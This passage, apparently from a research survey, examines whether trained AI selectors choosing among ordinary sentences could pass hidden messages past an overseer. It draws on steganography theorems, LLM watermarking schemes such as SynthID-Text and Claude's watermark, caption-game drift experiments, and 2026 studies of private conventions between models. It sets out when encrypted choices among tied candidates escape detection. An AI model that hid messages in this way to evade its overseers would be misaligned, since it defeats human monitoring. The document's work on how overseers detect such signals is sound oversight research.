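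Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016), in *Hard Communication Channels for Steganography*, found a similar limit for a source that produces digitally signed documents. A sender who can't forge signatures must choose among documents that already exist. If one-way functions exist, no efficient method, even one designed for this source, can hide a number of bits per document that grows faster than the logarithm of the key's length.

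The chance that none of twenty candidates has the right label is (1 − 1/2^w)^20:

| Hidden bits per message | Average draws needed | Chance that none of 20 candidates fits | Candidates needed to find a fit 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0001% | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.3% | 17 |
| 3 | 8 | 7% | 35 |
| 4 | 16 | 27.5% | 72 |
| 8 | 256 | 92% | 1,177 |

Spreading a secret over several messages takes far fewer draws than hiding it all in one. On average, hiding eight bits in one message takes 256 draws, while hiding one bit in each of eight messages takes 16 in total.

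### A selector with a job

So far, "ordinary" text has meant a random draw from the frozen model. But a selector would be trained to send good sentences, so its text should look like the best of N candidates, and a sender who imitates random draws would stand out.

A random draw scores below the frozen model's median half the time, while the best of twenty draws does so with probability (½)^20, or about once in a million messages. An overseer who can score the messages would almost immediately notice a sender using the two-draw method.

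A more careful sender might choose the best candidate that has the right label. With one hidden bit and twenty candidates, about 0.3% of its messages would score below the median, still some 3,000 times the rate expected without a hidden message. The overseer might have to read several hundred messages to find one that scores this low.

An overseer who also has the list of candidates can detect the hidden choice much faster. The top-scoring candidate has the wrong label half the time, and the selector must then send a different one, which the overseer can see. The chance that the selector can send the top-scoring candidate ten times in a row is about one in a thousand.

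With a fixed scoring rule and no ties, a selector whose overall text exactly matches genuine best-of-N text can't hide any information, because it has to send the best candidate every time. The hidden information and the overall text's divergence from unselected text can't add up to more than a fixed limit, and genuine best-of-N text reaches that limit through divergence alone. A prisoner writing letters doesn't face this restriction and can hide a message while imitating ordinary letters perfectly.

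The prisoners' theorem applies again when candidates tie. Suppose four candidates are equally good, and an honest selector would choose among them at random. A dishonest selector can use two encrypted bits to make the choice, and a receiver who knows the list and the key can read them. The encrypted bits look exactly like coin tosses, so even an overseer with the list and the scoring rule sees nothing wrong. Detection therefore depends on how much randomness the honest rule leaves.

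In practice, the overseer may not have an independent scoring rule. A trained selector learns its rule from reward, and any code it has learned would be part of that rule, so running the selector again on the same list would only confirm that it sent a candidate it scores highly. The Werewolf selector of Xu and colleagues also gives each candidate a probability instead of always sending the top one, so a surprising choice could be chance. To spot departures, the overseer needs a separate measure of message quality, and people's judgements are much less exact than the scores in these calculations.

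### Starting without a key

The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob already share a secret. A selector and a receiver that start training together don't have one. They may develop a convention, but they would store it in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An overseer with access to those weights has everything the receiver has, and can run the receiver on different sentences to see how it reacts. If the agents belong to another company and the overseer can't inspect them, the convention is closer to a real shared secret.

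Hopper and colleagues noted that steganography can also work with public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the receiver can decrypt it, so Alice and Bob don't need to share a secret in advance. But the receiver still needs a private key and the sender still has to encrypt the message, and it is hard to see why rewarding a small network for picking good sentences would teach it to do that.

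A learned convention is more likely to be a plain habit, such as mentioning the colour first more often when the supervisor is out. Anyone who later finds out when the supervisor was out can detect such a habit. With the earlier rates of 55% and 45%, and 500 messages of each kind, the difference is about three times its standard error, so an overseer who thinks to compare the rates would probably find it. The search is harder if the overseer doesn't know which feature of the sentence to count, because some features will differ by chance.

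In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) propose a test that doesn't require the overseer to know the code or what ordinary text looks like. They compare the receiver with a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both try the same task with and without the message, and the "steganographic gap" is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's. In the two-draw example with an even split of labels, the message raises the receiver's accuracy about the hidden bit from 50% to 75%, while the sentinel stays at 50%. The gap is therefore 25 percentage points, even though the text has exactly the same distribution as ordinary text.

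But the overseer has to choose the right task. If both agents are asked only where the red box is, the gap may be zero even though the message also reveals whether the supervisor is out. The sentinel also has to be as capable as the receiver, because a sentinel that is worse at using the plain meaning of a message would produce a gap too.

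## Watermarks that work by choosing among candidates

Several companies already watermark their language models' text by hiding a signal in the choice of words, so that someone with the right key can later check where a text came from. Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *MarkMyWords*, describe watermarking as steganography with a one-bit message, because the mark usually conveys only that it is present. The watermarks in this section leave the model unchanged and affect only which of its candidate texts or words is chosen. The program that makes the choice corresponds to the selector, and the detector to the receiver, but neither had to learn anything because designers wrote the selection rule and gave the detector its key.

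### Sending the candidate with the highest secret score

Bahri and Wieting (2024), in *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models*, designed a watermark for people who can request text from a model but can't see its internal probabilities. Their program builds a text out of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time:

1. The model writes N continuations of the text so far, each at most k tokens long.
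2. The program splits each continuation into overlapping runs of four tokens and combines each run with the key to compute a number between 0 and 1. The number looks random, but the same run and key always give the same number. If several candidates share a run, only one of them, picked at random, keeps its number.
3. It adds up each candidate's numbers and converts the total to a percentile, so that longer candidates have no advantage.
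4. It corrects the percentiles for repeated candidates, adds the candidate with the highest result to the text, and starts again from there.

The last step corrects a bias that also appears in the undetectability proofs, where allowing more than two draws could make a common sentence too rare. If the model writes sentence A 90% of the time and sentence B 10% of the time, then without this correction, choosing among ten candidates results in A being sent in only 67% of messages.

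Bahri and Wieting correct this by raising each percentile to the power N/c, where c is the number of times that candidate appears on the list. A candidate's chance of winning then equals its share of the list, so a candidate that fills nine of ten places wins 90% of the time. As in the two-draw proof, this has the same effect as picking one of the draws at random.

Their main theorem follows from this. For any prompt and any text, the watermarked program produces the text with the same probability as the model alone. A selection rule is called distortion-free if it has this property on average over random keys. The theorem assumes that the numbers left after step 2 are independent of one another, given how many copies of each candidate the list contains.

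Real text doesn't quite meet this condition, because phrases recur. Bahri and Wieting tested it by collecting the percentiles from 20 prompts, which should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 32 candidates of one token each, the distribution was off by at most 1.2 percentage points, a small but statistically significant deviation. The deviation grew to 9.2 points when they computed the numbers from single tokens instead of runs of four.

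Reusing a key also reduces variety. In an example from the paper, a model writes one of two sentences with equal probability. If the list of candidates is long, each sentence will make up nearly half of it, and the one that scores higher under the key will win almost every time. Each sentence still wins half the time across many keys, but a user who asks the same question repeatedly under one key will keep getting the same answer. The undetectability proofs avoided this problem because each message had its own labelling.

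### Reading the mark

The detector needs the key but not the model. It finds the distinct runs of four tokens in a text, recomputes their numbers and adds them up. In unmarked text the numbers average 0.5, so 100 of them should total about 50, with a standard deviation of 2.9. An unmarked text would total 57 or more only about 0.8% of the time, so a text that totals 57 has a p-value of about 0.8%. If the detector flags every text with a p-value below 1%, it will wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, provided the runs are independent.

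How far the mark raises the total depends on how much the candidates differ. In the simplest setting, each candidate is a single token. If the winning token makes up c of the N draws, its number averages N/(N + c). For twenty draws, this average ranges from 20/40, or 0.5, when all the draws are identical, which is the same as for unmarked text, to 20/21, or about 0.95, when they are all different.

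Bahri and Wieting turned this into a guarantee for single-token candidates. Pick one marked and one unmarked text at random, each with T distinct runs. The probability that the marked one scores higher is the AUC, which is 50% for a detector that only guesses. They proved that:

AUC ≥ 1 / (1 + 1/(3Tλ²α²)), where λ = (N/(N+1) − ½) / ln N

Here α is the average entropy of the N draws at each step, in nats. With twenty candidates, λ is 0.4524/2.9957, or 0.151. If α is one nat, the calculation for 100 tokens runs as follows:

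1. Each marked token's number averages at least ½ + λα, or 0.651.
2. The marked text's total is therefore higher by at least 15.1 on average.
3. The difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of at most √(T/3), or 5.8.
4. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any quantity falls far below its average, then gives an AUC of at least 0.872.

For 300 tokens, the average difference is at least 45.3 and the standard deviation is at most 10, so the AUC is at least 0.954. The average difference grows in proportion to the length, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length. Entropy matters more than length because α is squared in the formula. With one bit of entropy per token (0.69 nats) instead of one nat, the two guarantees fall to 0.77 and 0.91.

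The guarantee is cautious because Cantelli's inequality allows for distributions of any shape. A sum of 100 independent numbers is close to a normal distribution, which would put the AUC above 99% in the 100-token example. However, α is the entropy of the draws, and twenty draws usually have somewhat less entropy than the model because they miss many of the rarer words.

### How well detection works in practice

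In their main experiment, Bahri and Wieting used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to generate watermarked responses to 5,233 prompts. They cut the responses to seven lengths between 25 and 250 tokens and pooled the results. The table gives the AUC, in percent, for distinguishing these texts from the same model's ordinary random samples.

| Tokens per candidate | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 32 candidates |
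|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| 10 | 84.0 | 94.1 | 97.9 | 98.3 |
| 50 | 70.5 | 83.5 | 93.0 | 94.5 |

Longer lists stop helping early. With single tokens, even 1,024 candidates gave only 97.8%.

The bottom row is closest to choosing among ready-made sentences, since 50 tokens make roughly two sentences. At that length, a 250-token text contains only five choices, and the shortest texts contain only part of one. These figures also overstate how well the method would work where false alarms do serious harm. A stricter version of the score counts only false-alarm rates up to 1%, with guessing still scoring 50. On that version, 32 candidates scored 72.9 with 50-token candidates and 90.7 with single tokens.

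Detection was weaker for Gemma-7B-Instruct, with an AUC of 92.4% using 16 single-token candidates. Its ordinary text was much more predictable than Mistral's, with a perplexity of 1.6 compared with 3.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Weaker detection on more predictable text fits the theory, although Gemma also answered a different set of questions, which may have contributed.

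To check quality, Bahri and Wieting had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare the Mistral responses with ones made by always taking the most probable token. Ordinary random samples won 49.6% of the time, and watermarked texts with 50-token candidates won 47% to 49%. Those with ten-token candidates won 43% to 46%, a drop that the distortion-free theorem wouldn't predict.

### Choosing among whole texts

The simplest version of the idea is to write several complete texts and send the one with the lowest p-value. Giboulot and Furon (2024), in *WaterMax*, start from this version. If all N texts are different and the detector's false-alarm rate is f, they show that it finds the mark with probability:

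1 − (1 − f)^N

With twenty texts and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector finds the mark only 18% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, it would need more than three million texts to find the mark 96% of the time.

WaterMax divides the text into chunks and chooses a draft for each chunk. With nine chunks and fifteen drafts of each, the theoretical detection rate is 96% at a false-alarm rate of one in a million, and the model generates about as much text as it would for fifteen complete texts. Signals from separate choices add up quickly. With twenty candidates and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best possible detector finds the mark 18% of the time after one choice, 80% after two and 99% after three, as long as the candidates share no runs of tokens.

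Giboulot and Furon tested the method on 296 texts of up to 256 tokens generated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using sixteen chunks and ten drafts per chunk. The detection rate was close to 100% at a false-alarm rate of one in a million, with virtually no loss in perplexity. The detection rate stayed high even at low temperature, which makes word choices more predictable. A whole chunk can still vary when most of its individual words are nearly certain.

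Researchers disagree about whether WaterMax is distortion-free. Giboulot and Furon call it almost distortion-free, Bahri and Wieting say it is not, and *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists it as distortion-free. Bahri and Wieting are right under the strict definition. WaterMax doesn't correct for repeated drafts, so it sends common wordings too rarely, as with sentence A above. It can also use a search that forces the drafts to begin differently, which ordinary sampling wouldn't do. Both effects can be small enough to leave quality almost unchanged.

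### A knockout tournament for every word

The best-known watermark of this kind works on single tokens. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. For each new token, the key and the four preceding tokens determine one secret function for each round of a tournament. Each function gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1.

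In a three-round tournament, the program draws eight candidate tokens from the model, possibly with repeats, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher value under the first function wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The four winners compete in the second round under the next function, and the winner of the third round becomes the next token in the text. The detector recomputes the values and checks whether the text has more 1s than expected by chance.

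One round multiplies the probability of each word with a 1 by 2 − q and of each word with a 0 by 1 − q, where q is the total probability of all the words with a 1. Suppose the next word is "grey" with probability 0.6 and "overcast" with probability 0.4. If only "grey" has a 1, its probability rises to 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84, and if only "overcast" has a 1, the probability of "grey" falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If both words have the same value, nothing changes. Over many random functions, the probability of "grey" still averages 0.6, so a round favours neither word on average. This balance holds only with two competitors in each match. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as a stronger setting that does distort the text.

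The same calculation shows why predictable text is hard to mark. If one word has a probability of 0.99, a round can only change that to 0.9999 or 0.9801. Dathathri and colleagues usually ran 30 rounds, but each round leaves less entropy for the next. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) extends this result to all distortion-free watermarks built in layers. Bahri and Wieting also found that one strong choice worked slightly better than several weak ones. With 32 single-token candidates, their usual method reached 97.9%, while a tournament-like version with five keys reached 96.5%.

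A context that occurs twice in a response would push the choice in the same direction both times, which can cause loops. SynthID-Text avoids this by sampling normally whenever the four preceding tokens have already served as a context.

Dathathri and colleagues tested SynthID-Text's effect on quality by watermarking a random share of Gemini's real responses. Across about 20 million marked and unmarked responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, neither of which was statistically significant. Sander and colleagues also found no perceptible difference in 6,000 side-by-side comparisons of their own watermark, TextSeal, which also replaces the random choice of each token with a keyed one. They report that TextSeal is easier to detect than SynthID-Text when the responses are equally varied.

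These tests compare marked text with ordinary random samples, so they don't measure how much a hidden signal would reduce quality when a selector is meant to send the best candidate.

Anthropic also watermarks text from its Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text, which it introduced to comply with the European Union's AI Act, according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The mark is weaker in short passages, and in factual text and code, where often only one word is right. By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Only selected organisations could use the detector.

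### Looking for the mark without the key

Claude's watermark offers a rare chance to test how well an overseer without the key could detect a signal known to be there. Because these watermarks reuse a key, the same few words always bias the next choice in the same direction, and a patient tester could in principle notice the pattern. Researchers have detected SynthID-Text this way on models they had watermarked themselves.

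Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried a published test of this kind on Claude Fable 5.1. In the test, the model chooses one of four words after many different contexts, and the tester checks whether some contexts consistently shift the choice. The test did not detect the watermark in any of ten configurations. A redesigned version found a shift that was absent from two Claude models that were presumably still unmarked. But Fable had refused to answer more often in some contexts than in others, which broke the conditions set in advance, so the result was inconclusive under the planned analysis. An open model with no watermark also showed an equally large shift.

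Anthropic later added the watermark to the two comparison models, and one of them then developed a similar shift. Desyatirikov takes this as evidence that the watermark was the cause. Even so, the signal was hard to confirm for a tester who could choose the prompts, knew the general method and had been told by the company that the watermark was there. An overseer reading messages between agents would usually have none of these advantages.

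### From one bit to a message, and from a rule to a habit

A watermark can also carry a message. *MirrorMark* (2026) classes SynthID-Text as a zero-bit watermark, meaning that it signals only its own presence. But a designer could give each possible message its own key, and the detector could try every key to see which one fits. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text tested with messages of 16, 32 and 64 bits. Detection worked best with about 100 rounds, compared with the usual 30. Anthropic says that Claude's watermark contains nothing that could identify a user or a conversation.

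There is also evidence that a model can pick up a secret preference by training on marked text. In *Leave No TRACE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite several datasets with a SynthID-Text watermark, then trained three other models on the rewritten text. These models had no watermarking program or key, but their writing showed traces of the mark. For Llama-3.2-3B trained on medical questions and answers, the p-value was about 10^−172, based on the 40,000 least predictable of 100,000 tokens. The weakest result was a p-value of 0.05, for another model trained on the same data.

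These models learned to watermark by imitating watermarked text, whereas a selector trained only on reward has no such examples to copy.

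## An experiment in which a trained selector picked image captions

In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues ran the closest direct test of whether reward alone can teach a selector a private code, in the same study that set out the three kinds of language drift. They trained selectors to pick captions for pictures while the receiver learned alongside, then showed the same captions to people. If a caption helps the trained receiver more than it helps a person, it may have a meaning for the receiver beyond the ordinary meaning of its words.

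### A game with two pictures

The sender sees two pictures and knows which one is the target. It sends a sentence to the receiver, which the paper calls the listener. The listener sees the same two pictures and has to pick the target. Both agents get a reward of 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The listener needs one bit of information to choose correctly, and the sender can supply it openly by describing something that only the target shows.

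The pictures came from Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,000 cartoon scenes that often show two children called Mike and Jenny. Each scene came with several captions written by people. Lazaridou and colleagues made 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 hard pairs from pictures they had kept out of training. The pictures in a hard pair look much alike. All the results below are for hard pairs.

People also played both roles. When the sender picked one of the target's captions at random, without seeing the other picture, the listener was right 81% of the time. This rose to 97% when the sender could see both pictures and choose a caption that distinguished the target. Each figure comes from only 50 rounds, but the difference shows that a well-chosen ordinary caption can help a listener who shares no code with the sender.

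The frozen model was a small captioning network trained on the human captions. Its only input was the target picture, so it couldn't take the other picture into account. It generated 20 candidate captions for each game. The selector received both pictures and picked one of the captions. On the sender's side, the reward changed only the selector.

Lazaridou and colleagues used three kinds of listener. The joint listener learned during the same games as the selector. The fixed listener had learned beforehand from human captions and didn't change afterwards. A simple rule had picked those captions because they shared few words with captions of the other picture. The human listeners gave 400 judgements for each type of sender. They saw captions from several similar senders mixed together, so they couldn't adapt to any one sender.

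### Two ways to score a caption

The study compared two selectors. The "product of experts" turns the two pictures into a single set of numbers and scores each caption by how well its words match that set. The "noisy channel" compares a caption with each picture separately and estimates how likely a listener would be to choose the target after reading it. For a caption s, the scores are:

product of experts: A(s, given both pictures) × P(s)^λ

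noisy channel: B(target, given s and both pictures) × P(s)

P(s) is the frozen captioner's probability for the caption. A is a learned probability distribution over the 20 candidates, and B is a learned probability distribution over the two pictures. The product of experts leaves out P(s) when λ is 0 and includes it when λ is 1. Both selectors treat a caption as an unordered collection of words, so any code they learned had to depend on which words a caption contained.

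The table gives the share of hard pairs in which each listener chose correctly. It also includes senders whose language reward was free to change.

| Sender | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code invented from scratch for reward | 0.98 | – | 0.50 |
| Captioner retrained by reward | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Captioner trained on reward and captions together | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
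| Captioner alone, most probable words | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Product-of-experts selector, λ = 0 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Product-of-experts selector, λ = 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Noisy-channel selector | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Agents trained only with reward developed a nearly perfect code from 100 meaningless symbols, but people did no better than chance with it. People also did worse with a captioner retrained with reward than with the original captioner. One of the retrained captioner's messages was mostly the word "camping" repeated.

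The selectors avoided that damage, but with the product of experts, the joint listener's success rate was still 11 points higher than people's. Compared with the captioner alone, this selector raised the joint listener's success by 15 points and people's by only 3, and the gain for people was not statistically significant. The fixed listener, which had never trained with this selector, improved by 8 points, so about half of the joint listener's gain carried over to another machine listener, but much less carried over to people. The noisy-channel selector had no such gap, raising the joint listener's success by 6 points and people's by 8.

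The gap would have been easy to miss without human listeners. A year earlier, *Structural and functional learning for learning language use*, by Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, had tested a similar selector with only a joint listener. On hard pairs of cartoon scenes, the selector's success rose from 0.88 to 0.95 when they stopped tying its choices to the captioner's probabilities. They classed its messages as natural language, though they warned that a selector with many samples to choose from might come to call cats dogs.

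### Why one selector drifted more

The form of its learned score seems to have protected the noisy channel. Using the captioner's probabilities can't be the reason, because the product of experts had a gap with or without them. The product of experts merges the two pictures before it processes any caption, so it can learn that a certain word goes with a certain kind of pair, whether or not the word describes the target. A listener trained alongside it can learn the same association. The noisy channel in effect contains a small model of a listener, because it has to match the caption to each picture by the same measure, and the learned part of its score rises only if the target matches better.

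This form doesn't rule out a private code, because the selector's internal listener and the real one could both learn to match the word "hat" with darker pictures. In this experiment, they either didn't do this or did it too little to show in the scores.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tried to detect drift automatically by measuring how probable each message was as English and how probable it was as a description of the target. The average log probabilities, in that order, were −10.18 and −8.79 for the product of experts with λ = 0, and −10.02 and −8.59 for the noisy channel. For the captioner retrained by reward without a penalty, they were −442 and −280. These measures easily catch broken English, but an overseer who relied on them would have seen little difference between the two selectors.

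### Choosing among captions that people wrote

The 11-point gap could come from semantic drift, as in the caption "the tent is in the tree", where "tree" apparently meant the ground. Or it could come from pragmatic drift, which can occur even when every caption is true.

To separate the two, Lazaridou and colleagues removed the captioner. The product-of-experts selector now chose among up to five captions that people had written for the target picture. The researchers assumed these captions were fluent and true. They then varied how much of the system the reward could change, including each agent's image-recognition network.

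| What reward changed, besides the listener's language network | Joint listener | People | Joint listener's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector only | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Selector and the sender's vision | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Selector and both agents' vision | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

When only the selector learned, people understood the captions better than its partner did. As more of the system learned, the partner's success rose and people's fell, even though every caption was still one a person had written about the right picture. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that pragmatic drift can occur without any other kind of drift.

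All the rows count as selection-only designs, because none of them trained the model that writes the candidate captions. Counting only the top row would make such designs look better than they are. Training the sender's vision changes what the selector responds to, and training the listener's vision changes how the receiver interprets the situation, but neither adds sentences to the list of candidates. A design that freezes the language model and trains everything else belongs in the bottom row.

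### Mike has a hat

In one test game, the selector sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only have guessed which was the target, but the joint listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents had come to share an extra meaning for the sentence, perhaps that Mike's hat was yellow or that the target had darker pixels.

The example is a good illustration but weak evidence, because a listener that guessed would have been right half the time, and the researchers didn't establish which feature of the picture the listener used. Their suggestion about pixels has some support. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of research on agents that develop their own languages, describes an experiment by Bouchacourt and Baroni in which two agents played a similar game perfectly. The agents did just as well when the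 pictures were random noise, so they must have been signalling low-level details rather than what the pictures showed.

Five captions are more than enough for an agreement of this kind. Identifying the target picture takes one bit, and a choice among five options can carry up to 2.32 bits. Suppose the agents treat half of all captions as meaning "the darker picture" and the other half as meaning "the lighter one", regardless of their wording. If each caption is equally likely to fall in either half, at least one of five fits the target in 31 games out of 32. This code could therefore succeed about 97% of the time even if the words described both pictures equally well. With the captioner's 20 candidates, it would almost never fail.

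The joint listener's 0.88 was well short of the figure for a pure code, so training the selector alone found no such code, or only part of one. With both agents' vision trained, the listener reached 0.96, which is close to that figure. By itself, this is weak evidence of a code, because a human sender who chose openly among the same kind of captions reached 0.97.

### Other explanations for the gap

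Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Assuming again that each setting had 400 independent human judgements, the swing from 4 points behind to 8 points ahead is about five times its standard error. The fall in people's own success, from 0.92 to 0.88, is less certain, at 1.9 standard errors. These calculations account for random variation in the sample of games but not in training. The paper gives one figure per setting, and repeating the same training could have produced different habits.

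A more serious alternative is that the joint listener got better at recognizing cartoons. Its image-recognition network had first been trained on photographs, but the game used cartoons. Once reward could adjust that network, the listener may have become better at detecting a cartoon hat, which would have helped it even with captions that had no hidden message. This could explain why its score rose but not why people's scores fell, though the fall is the less certain of the two results. Testing a second machine listener with the same trained vision but no history with this selector would have distinguished between the explanations, but the study doesn't report such a test for these settings.

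A difference in skill between the joint listener and people can also hide a code. On human captions picked at random, the joint listener scored 0.74 and people scored 0.81, so if it matched people on the selector's captions, a private code might have made up the 7-point difference. In the selector-only setting, however, the joint listener improved by 14 points over random captions, which was similar to the gains of 11 or 12 points for people (the paper gives their score as 0.92 in one place and 0.93 in another) and 13 points for the fixed listener. If the selector's choices had a private meaning in that setting, it can't have contributed much to the joint listener's gain.

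Even without a prearranged code, machines may also get more out of a caption than people do. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) used an off-the-shelf captioner and an off-the-shelf program that matches captions to pictures, which had not been trained together for the task. The program had to pick the captioned frame from ten nearly identical video frames. It was right 27.9% of the time with the machine's captions and 17.4% with human ones. Dessì and colleagues then gave people the machine captions for a set of items on which the program was right exactly half the time. People were right 12.8% of the time, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing.

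The captions looked like plain English and often described the frames badly. The captioner and the search program used the same family of image-recognition network, so they may have missed the same things and made the same associations from the start. Lazaridou and colleagues' sender and listener also began with the same image-recognition network, so part of their gap could come from similarities in how they processed images rather than from a convention that the pair developed. The difference matters little to an overseer, because either way the receiver learns something that a person doesn't get from the words. But those similarities would exist before training begins, so stopping the two agents from learning together wouldn't remove them.

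The study has two other limits. First, the private meaning it looked for helped the agents with their official task of identifying the target. The reward didn't encourage the selector to reveal an unrelated secret, such as whether the warehouse supervisor is out. Second, the agents were tiny by 2026 standards. The selector ignored word order, so it couldn't use many of the differences between sentences that a modern one could. The absence of a gap in the selector-only setting is therefore weak reassurance about stronger systems.

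### Training against a listener that cannot learn

A sender and a listener can develop a convention only if both learn. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore retrained four of their senders with rewards from the fixed listener, which could no longer adapt to the sender's habits. The selectors again chose among the captioner's 20 sentences.

| Sender | People, after training with the joint listener | Fixed listener, after training with it | People, after training with the fixed listener |
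|---|---|---|---|
| Product-of-experts selector, λ = 0 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Noisy-channel selector | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Captioner retrained by reward, with a penalty | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Captioner trained on reward and captions together | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Fixing the listener raised the product-of-experts selector's score with people by 5 points, about twice the standard error. The noisy-channel selector had little to gain and barely changed. Fixing the listener helped only one of the two senders whose captioner reward could change.

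The remedy didn't close the gap for the product of experts, which still did 7 points better with the fixed listener than with people. Although the listener couldn't learn a new code, the selector could still learn the listener's quirks. If the listener linked the word "tree" with any large green area, for instance, the selector would get more reward by mentioning trees. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) likewise argues that a fixed listener largely prevents drift in meaning, but that a speaker can still exploit statistical oddities in the listener's behavior. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) measures this by switching listeners. Speakers with a large vocabulary did well in new games with the listener they had trained against, but much of that success did not carry over to a separately trained listener.

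A listener model that imitates people more closely should have fewer quirks for a speaker to exploit. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), speakers learned from listeners that estimate where a person would look while reading a description. The speakers' success with real people rose from 75.2% to 80.0%, and their average description shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0. The reward changed how the speakers wrote, so the result is relevant to the choice of listener but not to selection among candidate captions.

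A fixed listener helps guard against hidden messages because it can respond only to meanings it had before training began. If it learned those meanings from ordinary human captions, nothing would have taught it to connect a remark about a hat with the supervisor's whereabouts. But a fixed listener also never improves, which is one reason researchers are interested in methods, such as off-belief learning, that let both agents learn.

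### Choosing among 500 commands

The sentences a selector picks can also drift from their literal meaning when the receiver is still learning. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) studied a strategy game in which one network gave commands and another carried them out. The first network could only choose from the 500 commands that human players had used most often, such as "attack with dragon". When both networks learned from reward, they came to use commands in ways that didn't fit the words.

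Jacob and colleagues analysed a simpler game to show how this happens. The sender sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". A triangle calls for the red button and a square for the blue one. Let a be the probability that the sender gives the correct command, and b the probability that the receiver obeys it. The pair succeeds if the command is correct and the receiver obeys, or if the command is wrong and the receiver does the opposite:

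P(success) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when a and b are both 1 and also when both are 0, so the ordinary meanings earn no more reward than the reversed ones. Reward raises a when b is above ½ and lowers it when b is below ½, and a affects b in the same way. Jacob and colleagues proved that the meanings end up reversed whenever a + b is less than 1 at the start. For example, if the receiver starts out obeying 60% of the time and the sender starts out giving the correct command 30% of the time, the receiver will learn to do the opposite of what it reads.

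The proposed remedy is to give the receiver a second sender with the opposite task, in which a triangle calls for blue. If both senders start with the same habits, their influences on the receiver cancel out at first, so the receiver's initial leaning decides the outcome. A receiver that starts out obeying more than half the time keeps the ordinary meanings. The proof covers only agents as simple as these, but training on several versions of the strategy game at once also reduced the drift.

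An overseer can see this kind of drift by watching what the receiver does after "attack with dragon". It is less clear that several tasks would prevent a convention that leaves the literal meaning intact, because the receiver could obey every command correctly and still learn something extra from which of two equally suitable commands the sender chose.

### Later tests with language models

The caption study had no control using a second machine listener without the shared history. Two studies from 2026 include one. Both use pairs of language models. One model writes an English description of another model's internal activity, and its partner tries to reconstruct that activity from the description. The pair trains together to make the reconstruction accurate.

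*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) used artificial data whose true description was known exactly. In all five runs of the standard training, the pair came to depend on false wording. When Dingeto replaced the reader with an independently trained one, the share of this wording that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements still worked with the new reader, so it wasn't simply worse.

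Results were mixed for larger, publicly released pairs. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured how much a description helped a reader tell a true account of a conversation from slightly altered false ones. For a pair built on the model Qwen2.5-7B, the writer's own partner did no better than an outside reader. For a pair built on Gemma-3-12B, the partner's improvement was 12 percentage points larger than the outsider's, but when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, the outsider did better by 18 points. Private conventions seem to depend on the particular pair, even when the training method is the same.

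Training changed the writer in both studies, so they show that joint training can produce private meanings, but not that selection alone can. Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025) also trained or prompted the writer in *Hidden in Plain Text*, which found that hidden signalling can arise between language models under pressure from badly specified rewards. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a selection-only design. It found that some pairs of recent language models can come to attach private meanings to a choice among fixed, accurate sentences through repeated interaction, with no change to their weights.

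No one seems to have published a repeat of the caption experiment that uses a modern language model as the frozen writer, trains the selector on reward, and has people read the same messages for comparison.

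## Card players who choose among true hints

The caption experiment couldn't cleanly separate a private code from a receiver that was better than people at matching words to pictures, because nobody could calculate exactly how much information a caption's ordinary meaning conveyed. In the card game Hanabi, every hint is true and has an exact literal content, so a computer can do that calculation. When players succeed more often than the literal content allows, the most likely explanation is that they learned something from which true hint their partner chose.

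### Hints that can't lie

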